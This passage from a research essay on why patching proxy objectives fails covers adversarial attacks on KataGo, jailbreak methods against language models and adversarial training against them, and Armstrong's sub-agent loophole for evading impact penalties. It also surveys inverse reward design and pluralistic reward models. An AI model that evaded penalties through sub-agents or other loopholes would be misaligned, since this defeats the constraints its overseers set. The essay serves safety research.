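| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | Ring in a new place | 47% | 4,096 |
| More such practice, to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on the newer attacks too, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring with many exposed stones | 81% | 512 |
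| Vision transformer | Ring around small groups | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the new attacks closely resembled the old one. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the differences between the rings subtle and can easily defend against all of them. One exception is the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. An optimiser that can't use one exploit may therefore find a completely different one that a broader description of the first would not have covered.

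The defences did make attacks harder. The long-ring adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary, from the last of the nine rounds, still won 42% at 65,536 visits, but training it took 26% as much compute as training the network it attacked. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to beat them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. The 2022 work also described it as plausible that much more of this training would make attacks require too much compute to be practical.

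KataGo is an imperfect test of Arbital's argument because its objective is to win, which is exactly what its developers want, so there is no gap to exploit. The adversaries exploited errors in what the network had learned about how to win. Arbital describes a similar case, in which an imaginary early chess program keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge. The KataGo results are good evidence that training on examples of an error can leave similar errors in place. They are weaker evidence about penalties in an objective, though a learned reward model could plausibly have the same weakness.

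Later results on language models are more encouraging. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a model trained against an attacker that kept adapting to it. The training cut the success rates of two methods that write readable prompts to get harmful answers, PAIR from 45% to 7% and TAP from 49% to 10%. The success rate of a third method, GCG, fell only from 62% to 25%. The training had focused mainly on readable prompts, so the defence again worked best against attacks similar to those used in training. Even so, these methods adapt to the model they attack, and most of their attempts against the trained model failed.

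### One general penalty and the sub-agent loophole

A designer might try to write one penalty that covers every exploit of a broad kind, instead of patching each one. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli note that an agent can have too many bad side effects to penalise one by one. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises any shift in the agent's ability to achieve a randomly generated goal. An agent that smashes things or seizes control of them changes what it could achieve, so it is penalised. In large simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolve by simple rules, using one random goal for the penalty was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects.

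Stuart Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent could evade such a penalty by building another agent. In his grid world, robot A gets its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly A itself could reach a red button. Suppose this ability is 0.9 to the power of A's distance from the red button in steps. If A starts ten steps away and passes within one step of the red button on its way to the blue one, its ability rises from about 0.35 to 0.9 and it incurs a penalty.

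Now suppose A builds robot B, which A cannot command. B walks past the red button to the blue one while A stays where it was. The penalty applies only to A's power, and A is still ten steps from the red button, so the penalty is zero and A gets its full reward.

Building B must not trigger the penalty either. In Armstrong's design, A programs B to stand still for its first two turns, so that activating B doesn't change how quickly A could reach the red button. What B can do after that depends on the baseline used to measure change. Some versions compare each action of A with doing nothing on that turn. A can then do nothing forever and incur no further penalty, whatever B does. Other versions compare the world with one in which A had never acted. B is then less free, because if it headed for the red button, A could achieve the red-button goal just by waiting, and the penalty would rise. But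 the rule against A gaining the *power* to press the button has become a rule against anyone actually pressing it, which is much weaker.

The obvious patch, counting B's abilities as well, requires a definition of a sub-agent. Armstrong points out that B could be a boulder that A sets rolling towards the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could do if it wanted something else. A doesn't strictly need a second agent either. If A can stop itself from turning while it walks, it can go straight past the red button because it can no longer turn towards it.

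The loophole affects only penalties on gaining power. If A is penalised for *losing* the ability to reach the red button, it must either stay able to reach the button or keep B under its orders. Armstrong therefore judges, in his summary tables *Subagents and impact measures*, that a sub-agent mostly defeats attainable utility preservation as a way to limit power, but does not defeat *relative reachability*, a penalty that makes an agent keep many states of the world within reach.

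This distinction also resolves much of an apparent disagreement with Koen Holtman. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman expects that penalties which preserve flexibility will lead an agent to build only sub-agents it can easily stop or redirect. Those penalties punish a loss of ability, and Armstrong agrees that they would lead the agent to keep its sub-agent obedient. Holtman adds that the mathematics of sub-agents is largely unsolved, and that building an unstoppable one can be a winning move in some competitive situations.

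Armstrong's evidence is a set of small worlds he designed to expose the loophole and a mathematical argument that the loophole generalises. A penalty that used many goals would impose many more constraints on B, and it is unclear how easily a real system could satisfy them all. Still, his examples show that even a general penalty can have a loophole in its definitions, in this case in how it separates the agent from everything else.

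### New terms add new edges and weights

Each patch needs a definition of what it penalises and a weight that sets how much, so each one seems to give an optimiser two more things to exploit. This is an inference from how penalties work, and the evidence for it is scattered.

A penalty can fail because its weight is too low, and a weight that was high enough when the designers chose it can become too low when a price changes. Suppose the beneficiary AI's designers subtract 0.9 for every case that the AI has altered. Each altered case still adds 0.1 to the score, so 200 of them score 20, which beats the 10 clear cases. The penalty must exceed 0.95 before the clear cases win. If the price of an altered case then halves to 0.25, the budget covers 400 of them, and the penalty must exceed 0.975. The 100 points that Arbital's programmers subtract for some drug-related events could also be too few.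 If a persuasive campaign that puts a million people on heroin counts as one event, the AI may gain far more than the 100 points it loses.

The designers could set the penalty at 1 or more, so that the AI never gains from altering a case. More would then depend on how they define "altered". Real help can also raise a case's score, since a well-fed animal may do better on the test than a starving one. To avoid penalising that, suppose the designers allow increases of up to 0.05. The AI can now exploit this new threshold along with the old one at 0.5, by looking for cases that score 0.46 and raising them to 0.51.

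Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame, found that warships could serve as fuel tenders at the rear and swap places with damaged ships at the front. For the 1982 tournament, the directors changed the rules so that swapping took longer. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

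Defences have also become targets in recent work. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents took turns writing attacks on a simulated walking robot's software and defences for it. In the fifth and sixth of eight rounds, the attackers shifted towards attacking the new defence itself. The study included only one such run, so the timing may be due to chance.

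Designers can remove the problem that weights create by ranking their objectives instead. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps five objectives in strict order, with deference to humans first, low impact fourth and the task itself last. No amount of success at the task can then outweigh a breach of a higher objective. Somebody still has to define low impact, though, and that definition will have edges to exploit.

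A patch can also share the flaws of the score it is supposed to correct. The diagnostic in the legal-reasoning study, for example, would have been useless as a penalty because it measured the same features as the proxy. A patch is more likely to help if it depends on something the original score did not measure.

### When patches work

Patches work when someone can verify that they leave no similar exploit open. This is easiest in a closed domain. A noughts-and-crosses program that is banned from opening in one corner can use any of the other three, which are equivalent, but its designers can see all four corners and ban them together. A known list of defects can be handled the same way. When Wahi's agents copied answers from old files, he removed the files and the agents' tools, which left them nothing to copy.

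An exact check can also suffice in a domain that is too large to list. The rule that stopped the passing attack on KataGo works because a program can determine, with no borderline cases, whether KataGo has a legal move outside its territory. The ring attack had no comparable fix, because nobody had an exact test for whether a large ring of stones was safe. The repair to AlphaEvolve's triangle score ruled out every way of scoring better than the true answer, not just one trick, so it also covered ways nobody had thought of.

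Even a good patch protects only against the exploits it covers, as the ring attack showed. An incomplete patch may still be worth having if the attacker is an outsider with a limited budget, or if the system's options won't grow. Developers who keep making an AI more capable can't safely assume either condition holds.

Two chatbot developers have recently moved their published rulebooks some way from detailed rules towards reasons and judgment. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a constitution that explains why it wants them to behave in certain ways. It argued that models need to apply broad principles to use good judgment in new situations, whereas specific rules can work badly in situations that nobody anticipated. It kept some "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour, because rules can be more predictable, transparent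 and testable. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, such as faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. However, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules but kept most other rules as defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one and still a set of rules. He also points out a new instruction that the model should not get round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, which in effect patches the sub-agent loophole.

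## How can a contested judgment be written into an objective as uncertainty?

A designer who tells an AI to avoid one particular thing usually wants it to avoid other things too. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) proposes that the AI treat "avoid X" as information about what matters, rather than as a rule that covers only X. The objective then has two parts: *W*, the designers' best guess at the true objective, and Δ, an account of how that guess may be wrong. Armstrong compares *W* to the photos that developers use to train an image classifier. A classifier that took "dog" to mean only the dogs in its training photos would be useless, so developers make it treat the photos as examples of something wider.

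He thinks that an AI's designers have this option but an employer does not. An employer who wants a successful company may reward managers for the share price because she needs a target she can check. A more complicated goal would give self-interested managers more ways to misbehave. An AI that adopts its objective as its own has no separate interest to pursue, so the objective can include things that are hard to measure. This assumes that the AI adopts the objective, which training does not guarantee.

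### The baby and the vases

In Armstrong's example, a robot must cross a grid to reach a flag, and it loses 1 point for every turn before it gets there. If that is the whole objective, the robot runs over a baby on the way, so the designers subtract 100 points for doing that. The robot now goes round the baby and crushes some vases, which the designers also valued but had left out of the objective.

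The designers then add to the grid six types of object whose value the robot does not know. They label some examples by hand, rather than every type, and let the robot generalise. It concludes that people value about one type in six, and that a valued object is worth a tenth as much as a baby, so crushing one loses 10 points. The best route takes nine turns and crushes two unknown objects, which gives an expected reward of −9 − 10(2/6) ≈ −12.33. Crushing an unknown object lowers the expected reward by about 1.67 points, so the robot would take one extra turn to spare an object, but not two extra turns.

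The robot still doesn't know which objects matter, and it may crush a valuable one. But the penalty for crushing the baby no longer implies that everything else is fine to crush. That implication is why the robot damaged the vases.

Armstrong also wants the robot to correct for its designers' overconfidence. Suppose they first estimate that they value one object in twelve, then raise this to one in nine after the robot crushes too many things they care about. People keep telling them that the estimate is too low, so they raise it to one in six and stop there. In hindsight, the right figure is one in three. A robot that treats the estimates as evidence can notice that they are always too low and go straight to one in three. Crushing an unknown object then loses 3.33 points on average, and the best route crushes only one. If people valued still more of the objects, the robot would take the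 longest and safest route.

This correction works because the model has a single unknown number and people's complaints reveal which way it is wrong. Armstrong mentions other ways *W* could be wrong, such as if people care only that one object of each type survives, or value some objects only in pairs. The robot can't learn such preferences unless its model can represent them, and designers may leave out possibilities they have never thought of.

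When Wei Dai asked in the comments what form Δ would take, Armstrong replied that the general procedure was "more aspirational and underdevelopped". The example therefore shows how a robot could use Δ, but little about where Δ comes from.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

An earlier method, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), obtains something like Δ from the reward itself. It treats the reward that a designer writes as an observation about the reward she wants. It assumes that the written reward probably leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, but may be a poor guide elsewhere.

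In their model, a robot's route has features, such as the number of dirt and grass squares it crosses, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Let *w* be the true weights, *v* the weights the designer wrote, and *M* the training environment. If a robot follows *v* in *M*, its routes have average features *φ*(*v*). The probability that the designer writes *v* is

*P*(*v* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(*β* *w*·*φ*(*v*)).

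The product *w*·*φ*(*v*) is how good the resulting behaviour is by the true weights. The number *β* measures the designer's skill. At zero she picks a proxy at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the robot's belief about the true weights after it sees *v*:

*P*(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) exp(*β* *w*·*φ*(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*).

*P*(*w*) is the robot's belief before it sees *v*, and *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Dividing by *Z*(*w*) stops the robot from favouring true weights that would make all behaviour score highly.

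For example, suppose the written reward sends the robot over eight dirt squares, and the only other reward the designer could have written sends it over four grass squares. The robot knows that the true reward is −0.1 for each dirt square, but not whether it is −0.1 or −0.5 for each grass square. With *β* = 1, the probability that the designer would write the first reward is 0.77 if the true value for grass is −0.5, and 0.40 if it is −0.1. If the robot initially thought the two values equally likely, it should now give −0.5 a probability of about 0.66.

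Suppose the robot meets lava, which the training environment did not contain. No route there crossed lava, so the formula always multiplies the weight on lava by zero. True weights of −100, 0 and +100 therefore fit the written reward equally well. The robot can infer that the designer's omission of lava is no evidence that lava is harmless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In the easiest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 noisy readings per square, and the designer's reward came from examples of dirt, grass and target squares.

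A robot that took the written reward literally was prone to drive through the lava. The other robot sampled possible rewards from its posterior and chose the route whose lowest reward across those samples was highest, though other decision rules are possible. It reliably avoided lava in the simple versions and did much better than the literal robot when the reward depended directly on the raw readings.

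Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled lava as the target. The test that counts anything above 0.5 as a beneficiary has the same fault, because it gives a doubtful case a definite label before the objective can account for the doubt.

The method requires more than these results suggest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists, among the things the robot must already know, the set of rewards the designer could have chosen and how a robot would behave under each. The robot also needs a prior that gives some weight to the true reward or something close to it. The Lavaland experiments used simulated designers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that real designers may make systematic errors that the model leaves out.

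Planning with uncertain goals has since worked on a much larger scale. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance games, in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but the paper's game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, because the goal is a house in an environment based on Minecraft. The assistant watches the person build, predicts what the house will look like, and plans with those predictions. A simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house in 200 actions. With the assistant's help, the pair completed 80% and the person took 158 actions. In one case, the assistant also responded to a correction the way Armstrong wants an AI to respond to a patch. It had built the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

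### When people disagree

In Lavaland and the Minecraft game, somebody knows the right answer. The designer would say that lava is bad if asked, and the player knows which house to build. When people disagree about a question, there is no such person to consult, and developers often hide the disagreement by averaging people's answers.

The reward model behind a chatbot usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effect of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the choices but that the reward model can't see, such as who made them. In their example, a company that makes an assistant for college applicants asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. If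 80% of the users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance (−1), while the other 20% find it very useful (+10), its average value is 1.2. But 80% of the choices would go against it, so the assistant would learn to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. The score reflects how many people prefer an answer but, only to a limited extent, how much they care. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from preference comparisons alone, however many there are.

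Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, answer *a* has a mean score *μₐ* and a spread *σₐ*, and the probability that somebody prefers *a* to *b* is

Φ((*μₐ* − *μ_b*) / √(*σₐ*² + *σ_b*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If the mean of *a* is higher by 1 and both spreads are 1, people should choose *a* 76% of the time. If both spreads are 3, they should choose it only 59% of the time. The model learns the means and spreads that best fit the actual choices. A large spread here does not mean that data is scarce, and it would remain with unlimited data.

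Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on a dataset in which people had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, without telling the models which standard applied to each pair. The statistic *r*² measures how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness half, but 0.53 for one trained on both, so the method had detected that information about the scores was missing from the text. A version that used a fixed list of possible scores showed the same pattern with lower figures (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so *r*² is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure.

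Learning a distribution gave no protection by itself, and helped only when the models used it to rank answers pessimistically. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The two distributional models did so 31% and 32% of the time when they ranked answers by average score, but 20% and 13% of the time when they ranked them by the 1st percentile of each answer's score distribution.

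Later work has tried to make the distributions more faithful. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that choices between pairs cannot determine the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and every spread in the formula above leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The paper solves this with two extra labels per answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. An answer that clears them with probabilities of 84% and 50% must have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. In the paper's experiments, however, the labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so the scale depended on another proxy.

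A mean and a spread also imply a single peak, which is misleading when people fall into camps. If half the raters give an answer 0 out of 4 and the other half give it 4, a bell curve fitted to the ratings peaks at 2, a score nobody gave. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which several people had rated each answer from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 28% of the answers had ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings.

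One reward model turns random noise into a possible score in a series of small steps, and repeats this to build up a distribution that can have several peaks. It produced separate peaks for 63% of the answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point, so separate peaks are only a rough sign of real disagreement among raters.

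*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to keeping several readings in one objective. Its method uses a weighted set of reward functions, each of which ranks all the answers consistently. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, the functions that agree with them should have a total weight of about 0.7. A small set is enough for a good approximation, because the number of functions needed to keep the average squared error within *ε* grows only in proportion to 1/*ε*.

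Even a perfect match with the votes does not show which camps exist. Suppose half of the people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every vote between two answers is then a tie. The votes would also all be ties if half ranked the answers B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but everyone's second choice would then be A instead of B. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any weighted set that fits the votes, so a designer should not assume that the functions in it represent real groups.

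### Ignorance, fuzziness and disagreement about values

A split vote does not show why people disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that annotators may differ because the material is ambiguous, they interpret it differently or they hold different values. Similar weights can therefore reflect different reasons for disagreement.

| Source of uncertainty | Example with borderline cases | What a weight stands for | What could settle it |
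|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of a fact | Whether a case can benefit from help at all | A probability | Investigation |
| A concept with no sharp boundary | Where the word "beneficiary" stops applying | How well an extension of the word fits | A decision about how to extend it |
| Disagreement about values | How much helping a borderline case matters | A share of influence | Perhaps only a vote or a compromise |

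Armstrong calls a concept's lack of a sharp boundary its *fuzziness*. Unlike ignorance, fuzziness would remain even with complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains. He imagines someone who has never thought about population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. A hundred simulations introduce her to the subject in slightly different ways. In 45 of them she decides to maximise total well-being, in 15 she prefers to maximise average well-being, and in 40 she chooses a compromise. Her potential opinions are now fully known, but somebody still has to decide what her "actual" opinion is. They could choose the most common answer, weight the three answers by how often she gave them, or weight them equally.

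A concept can also become fuzzy as knowledge grows. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong says that the everyday idea of temperature led directly to at least two later concepts. One is the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy, and the other is about how hot or cold people feel. Neither is a mistake, and a rule written in terms of the old idea could refer to either.

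Wei Dai objected that an AI whose objective stays fuzzy forever will waste resources on values that people might have had but don't. Armstrong conceded that the fuzziness would never fully go away, but he considers the loss acceptable if the alternative is a high chance of maximising the wrong thing, especially if extra resources add less and less value. This trade seems reasonable when committing to a wrong answer would be disastrous, but for a minor question the designers might do better to pick an answer.

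People who know the same facts and use words in the same way can still disagree about values. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, there are no correct weights for an AI to discover. A designer can postpone the problem by keeping several objectives separate, but the AI must eventually choose one action, and that choice involves a weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision.

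If Spizzirri is right, a weight of 0.1 on a disputed value is not an estimate of anything, and no experiment could show it to be wrong. Explicit weights can still be useful because they show how the competing views are weighed. A cut-off at 0.5 also weighs them, by giving one view all the weight, but few people will notice that it does.

### Are there true values to recover?

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argues that people may have no single set of true values for an AI to discover. To infer someone's values, an AI must decide what counts as part of the person, what to do when she says different things at different times, and how to extend the result to situations she has never faced. These decisions have no uniquely correct answers, and different answers can lead the AI to infer very different values. Much work on learning human values instead treats them as an unknown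 fact that an AI could learn by watching people for long enough.

One reader replied that this shows only that values are hard to infer, and that a good description of them might still exist. Another objected that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with her. Steiner responds to this kind of worry by comparing different sets of inferred values with each other instead of with a hidden standard. Under this approach, an AI can still fail, for example by interpreting people in a way they would reject or by settling their inner conflicts in a way they dislike.

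Designers don't have to resolve this dispute. If two careful teams can study the same people and reach different conclusions about borderline cases, an objective that contains only one team's conclusion is fragile whether or not a true answer exists. But the dispute does affect what designers should expect from more data, because if Steiner is right, the weights may never converge on a single reading.

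Adding more models of human behaviour does not avoid the problem either. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Steiner pointed out that the model that best predicts people would be something like a microscopic physical description, which contains no intentions. An AI that scored models by prediction alone would come to favour that description. Somebody has to decide what sort of description of people is acceptable, which is itself a contested judgment.

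### From a cut-off to weighted readings

A designer can turn a hidden cut-off into explicit uncertainty in four steps: isolate the contested judgment, list its possible interpretations, assign each a weight, and record who set the weights. This procedure is an inference from the work above, not an established method.

Designers can isolate the judgment by separating the disputed question from everything undisputed. In the beneficiary example, the budget and prices are known, and everyone agrees that clear cases count. People disagree about whether a borderline case is a beneficiary, a question the 0.5 test currently decides. The designers should keep the test score as a measurement but stop using it to settle that question. They still have to say which cases are borderline, and a sharp line there could become a new definitional edge.

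Each reading must be definite enough to score a plan. "Borderline cases matter to some extent" is too vague, because two people could apply it to the same plan and get different scores. The designers could use two readings:

- **"Borderline cases count"**: each one is a beneficiary, just like a clear case.
- **"Borderline cases do not count"**: none of them is a beneficiary.

Designers could add other readings, such as one in which a borderline case counts half as much as a clear one. Any reading they leave out has a weight of zero, so they should ask people who disagree with them what is missing.

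In this illustration, the reading "borderline cases count" gets a weight of 0.1 and the other reading gets 0.9. The weights apply to the question as a whole, so either all 200 borderline cases count or none of them do. For Armstrong's robot, by contrast, each type of object has its own one-in-six chance of being valuable. The designers should also say what the 0.1 stands for. If it is a probability that the cases can benefit from help, new evidence should change it. If it is the share of influence given to a minority view, evidence about the cases may be irrelevant, but a change in who takes part would matter.

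Whoever sets the weights controls much of the objective, so their source matters. *Hidden Consensus* cites work by Ali and colleagues showing that the choice of annotators and the way their disagreements are handled can change how a trained model behaves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises the question of what it means to align an AI with "the people" if their preferences differ. The survey also reports that finding the policy with the highest average reward across different types of people may require knowing who gave which answer, information that datasets often omit.

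*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that learns a few basic reward functions and expresses each annotator's preferences as a weighted mix of them. The annotators are potential members of a jury, so each set of weights stays linked to a particular person. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove reward functions that differ sharply from the majority with little loss of accuracy, but a designer who does this is choosing to exclude some people's views.

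For the beneficiary example, the record should state that the designers chose 0.1 themselves, what they meant by it, whom they consulted and when they will review it. Spizzirri mainly objects to specifications that nobody can revise once they are in use, and a review date partly answers that objection. The record should also show whether the owner of the borderline cases helped set the weight, since the owner would earn more if it rose.

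## How must an AI act on that uncertainty for the exploit to stop paying?

An AI can represent its uncertainty correctly and still choose the plan it would choose if it were certain the proxy was right. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong writes the true objective as the proxy plus an unknown error, and supposes that the AI considers every possible error as likely as its opposite. When the AI averages over the errors, they cancel and only the proxy remains, so it maximises the proxy even though it recognises that the proxy may be badly wrong.

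People usually know more than that. Armstrong's example is a nail factory whose AI counts straight pieces of metal instead of nails. A powerful AI that maximised straight metal would probably make very few nails, so nobody expects the error to favour metal and nails equally. Armstrong therefore tells the AI that maximising the proxy does less good than some default policy. Suppose the default policy scores 10 on the proxy and the maximising one scores 100. For the default to be better, the error must be more than 90 points lower under the maximising policy than under the default. The AI discards every possible error that doesn't meet this condition and averages over the rest, so the maximising policy no longer looks best.

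This helps less than it seems to because, as one reader pointed out, the extra fact concerns a single policy. A very different policy that scores 99 might exploit another flaw in the proxy, and the AI has learned nothing about that one. To avoid both, it needs to know something about how value works in general.

### What makes an average hedge

In another of Armstrong's examples, a robot earns 1 point for every turn it spends on the correct one of two squares. It gives the left square a 50.1% chance of being correct and the right square 49.9%, and it never finds out which is correct. To maximise its expected points, it goes left and stays there forever, so the almost even chance that the right square is correct has no effect on what it does.

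Armstrong defends the robot by arguing that supporters of either square would have agreed to back the likelier one before they knew which it was, because moving back and forth wastes turns. He thinks the result feels wrong because most things people value have diminishing returns. For example, a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. If each further turn on a square earned slightly less than the one before, the robot would keep returning to both squares.

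The robot's choice also depends on the options available. Suppose a third square is worth 0.7 points per turn if "left" is correct and 0.5 if "right" is. Its average is about 0.60, which beats 0.501 for the left square, so the robot chooses the compromise. But if the third square were worth 1.5 if "left" is correct and −0.1 if "right" is, its average would be about 0.70, and the robot would go there even though it would lose points under the less likely reading.

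An AI can also know that people value many things its objective doesn't include. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* models this with 1,005 variables that all start at zero. People care about five known variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but the AI doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and investing an amount in a variable raises it to the square root of that amount. Some of the unknown variables are "stiff", which means they need 40 times the investment to reach the same level. The table, calculated from this description, shows what the AI does under three definitions of value if 40 variables are stiff.

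| What the AI maximises | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown | Each stiff unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected mean of all 105 valued variables | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 valued variables | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The first row shows the usual failure of a proxy that leaves things out. In the second, the AI spends about two thirds of its budget on variables that each have only a one-in-ten chance of mattering, because the first small investment in a neglected variable is very productive. It still neglects the stiff variables. In the third row, value depends on whichever valued variable is lowest. At least one of the 40 stiff variables is almost certainly among the 100 valued variables, so the AI raises every variable to the same level and spends 62% of its budget on the stiff ones.

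Armstrong prefers the cautious plan because he thinks human value is fragile, so that losing one important thing can ruin the rest. The AI maximises expected value in every row, and only the definition of value changes, but that definition has to be right. If value is really the mean of the 105 variables, the cautious plan scores 0.62, while spending everything on the known five would score 0.67 and the second plan 1.15. When a reader asked how the model deals with adversaries, the answer was "It doesn't, not really." The model also starts from a complete list of candidates.

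The stiff variables also show that the true objective may be harder to satisfy than its rivals. Suppose a reading with a weight of 0.7 gains 0.1 points per unit of budget and one with a weight of 0.3 gains a full point. Spending a unit on the less likely reading raises the weighted average by 0.3, compared with 0.07 for the more likely one. Armstrong proposes rescaling the readings so that none dominates merely because it is easy to satisfy, but he concedes that every standard way of doing this introduces small distortions.

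### Four rules for the same budget

The beneficiary AI gives a weight of 0.1 to the reading "borderline cases count" and 0.9 to "borderline cases do not count". The decision rule determines how much the owner of the borderline cases earns.

| Rule | Spent on clear cases | Spent on borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off at 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Linear average | 0 | 100 |
| Average, with value as a square root | 85 | 15 |
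| Best worst case | 100 | 0 |

The linear average multiplies the number of beneficiaries under each reading by that reading's weight and adds the results. The clear plan helps 10 beneficiaries under both readings, so it scores 10. The borderline plan helps 200 under one reading, which has a weight of 0.1, and none under the other, so it scores 0.1 × 200 = 20. Replacing the cut-off with explicit uncertainty lowers the borderline plan's score from 200 to 20, but the AI still chooses it. It would do so at any weight above 0.05, or above 0.025 if the owner halves the price.

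Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness. *Accounting for Context* (2026) illustrates it with a robot that chooses between two rooms. A utilitarian theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while a duty-based theory scores them 0 and 3. The weights on the theories depend on the room, and the averages are 0.2 for the left and 1.2 for the right, so the robot goes right. If someone divided the duty-based scores by ten, that theory would still rank the rooms the same way, but the right room's average would fall to 0.12 and the robot would go left.

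Scale affects the beneficiary AI in the same way. If the designers rescale each reading so that its best plan scores 1, the borderline plan scores 0.1 and the clear plan scores 0.905. The borderline plan would then win only if the reading that counts borderline cases had a weight above about 0.51, and making those cases cheaper would barely help the owner. But rescaling treats helping 200 beneficiaries under one reading as no better than helping 10 under the other. Someone who thinks the borderline cases might count could reasonably object that this ignores how many of them there are, which is the most important fact about them.

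Under the third rule, the value of a plan under each reading is the square root of the number it helps. If the AI spends *x* on clear cases, it maximises

0.1 √(200 − 1.9*x*) + 0.9 √(0.1*x*),

and the maximum is at *x* ≈ 85. (If it can help only whole cases, the best plan is 9 clear and 20 borderline.) The AI starts to buy borderline cases at the same weight as before, 0.05, but it does so gradually. It spends 15 on them at a weight of 0.1, 52 at 0.2 and 77 at 0.3, whereas the linear average jumps from 0 to 100. A small mistake in the weight therefore does less damage. The exploit still pays a little, however, and if the price of a borderline case halves, the owner's income rises from 15 to about 31.

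The square root is also hard to justify here, except as another patch to stop the exploit. Friendship and fun plausibly have diminishing returns, but the two-hundredth person an AI helps may matter just as much as the first.

Under the best-worst-case rule, the AI compares plans only by their lowest results. Every unit of budget spent on borderline cases lowers the result under "borderline cases do not count", so the AI spends nothing on them, whatever their price, and the exploit no longer works. The rule also ignores the weights, so the AI would make the same choice even if the designers were 99% sure that borderline cases count. Another cautious rule is to minimise the largest shortfall from the best plan under each reading. An AI following that rule would spend 95 on borderline cases, because it could fall short by up to 190 beneficiaries if they count but only by 10 if they don't.

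### Can an average protect the true reading?

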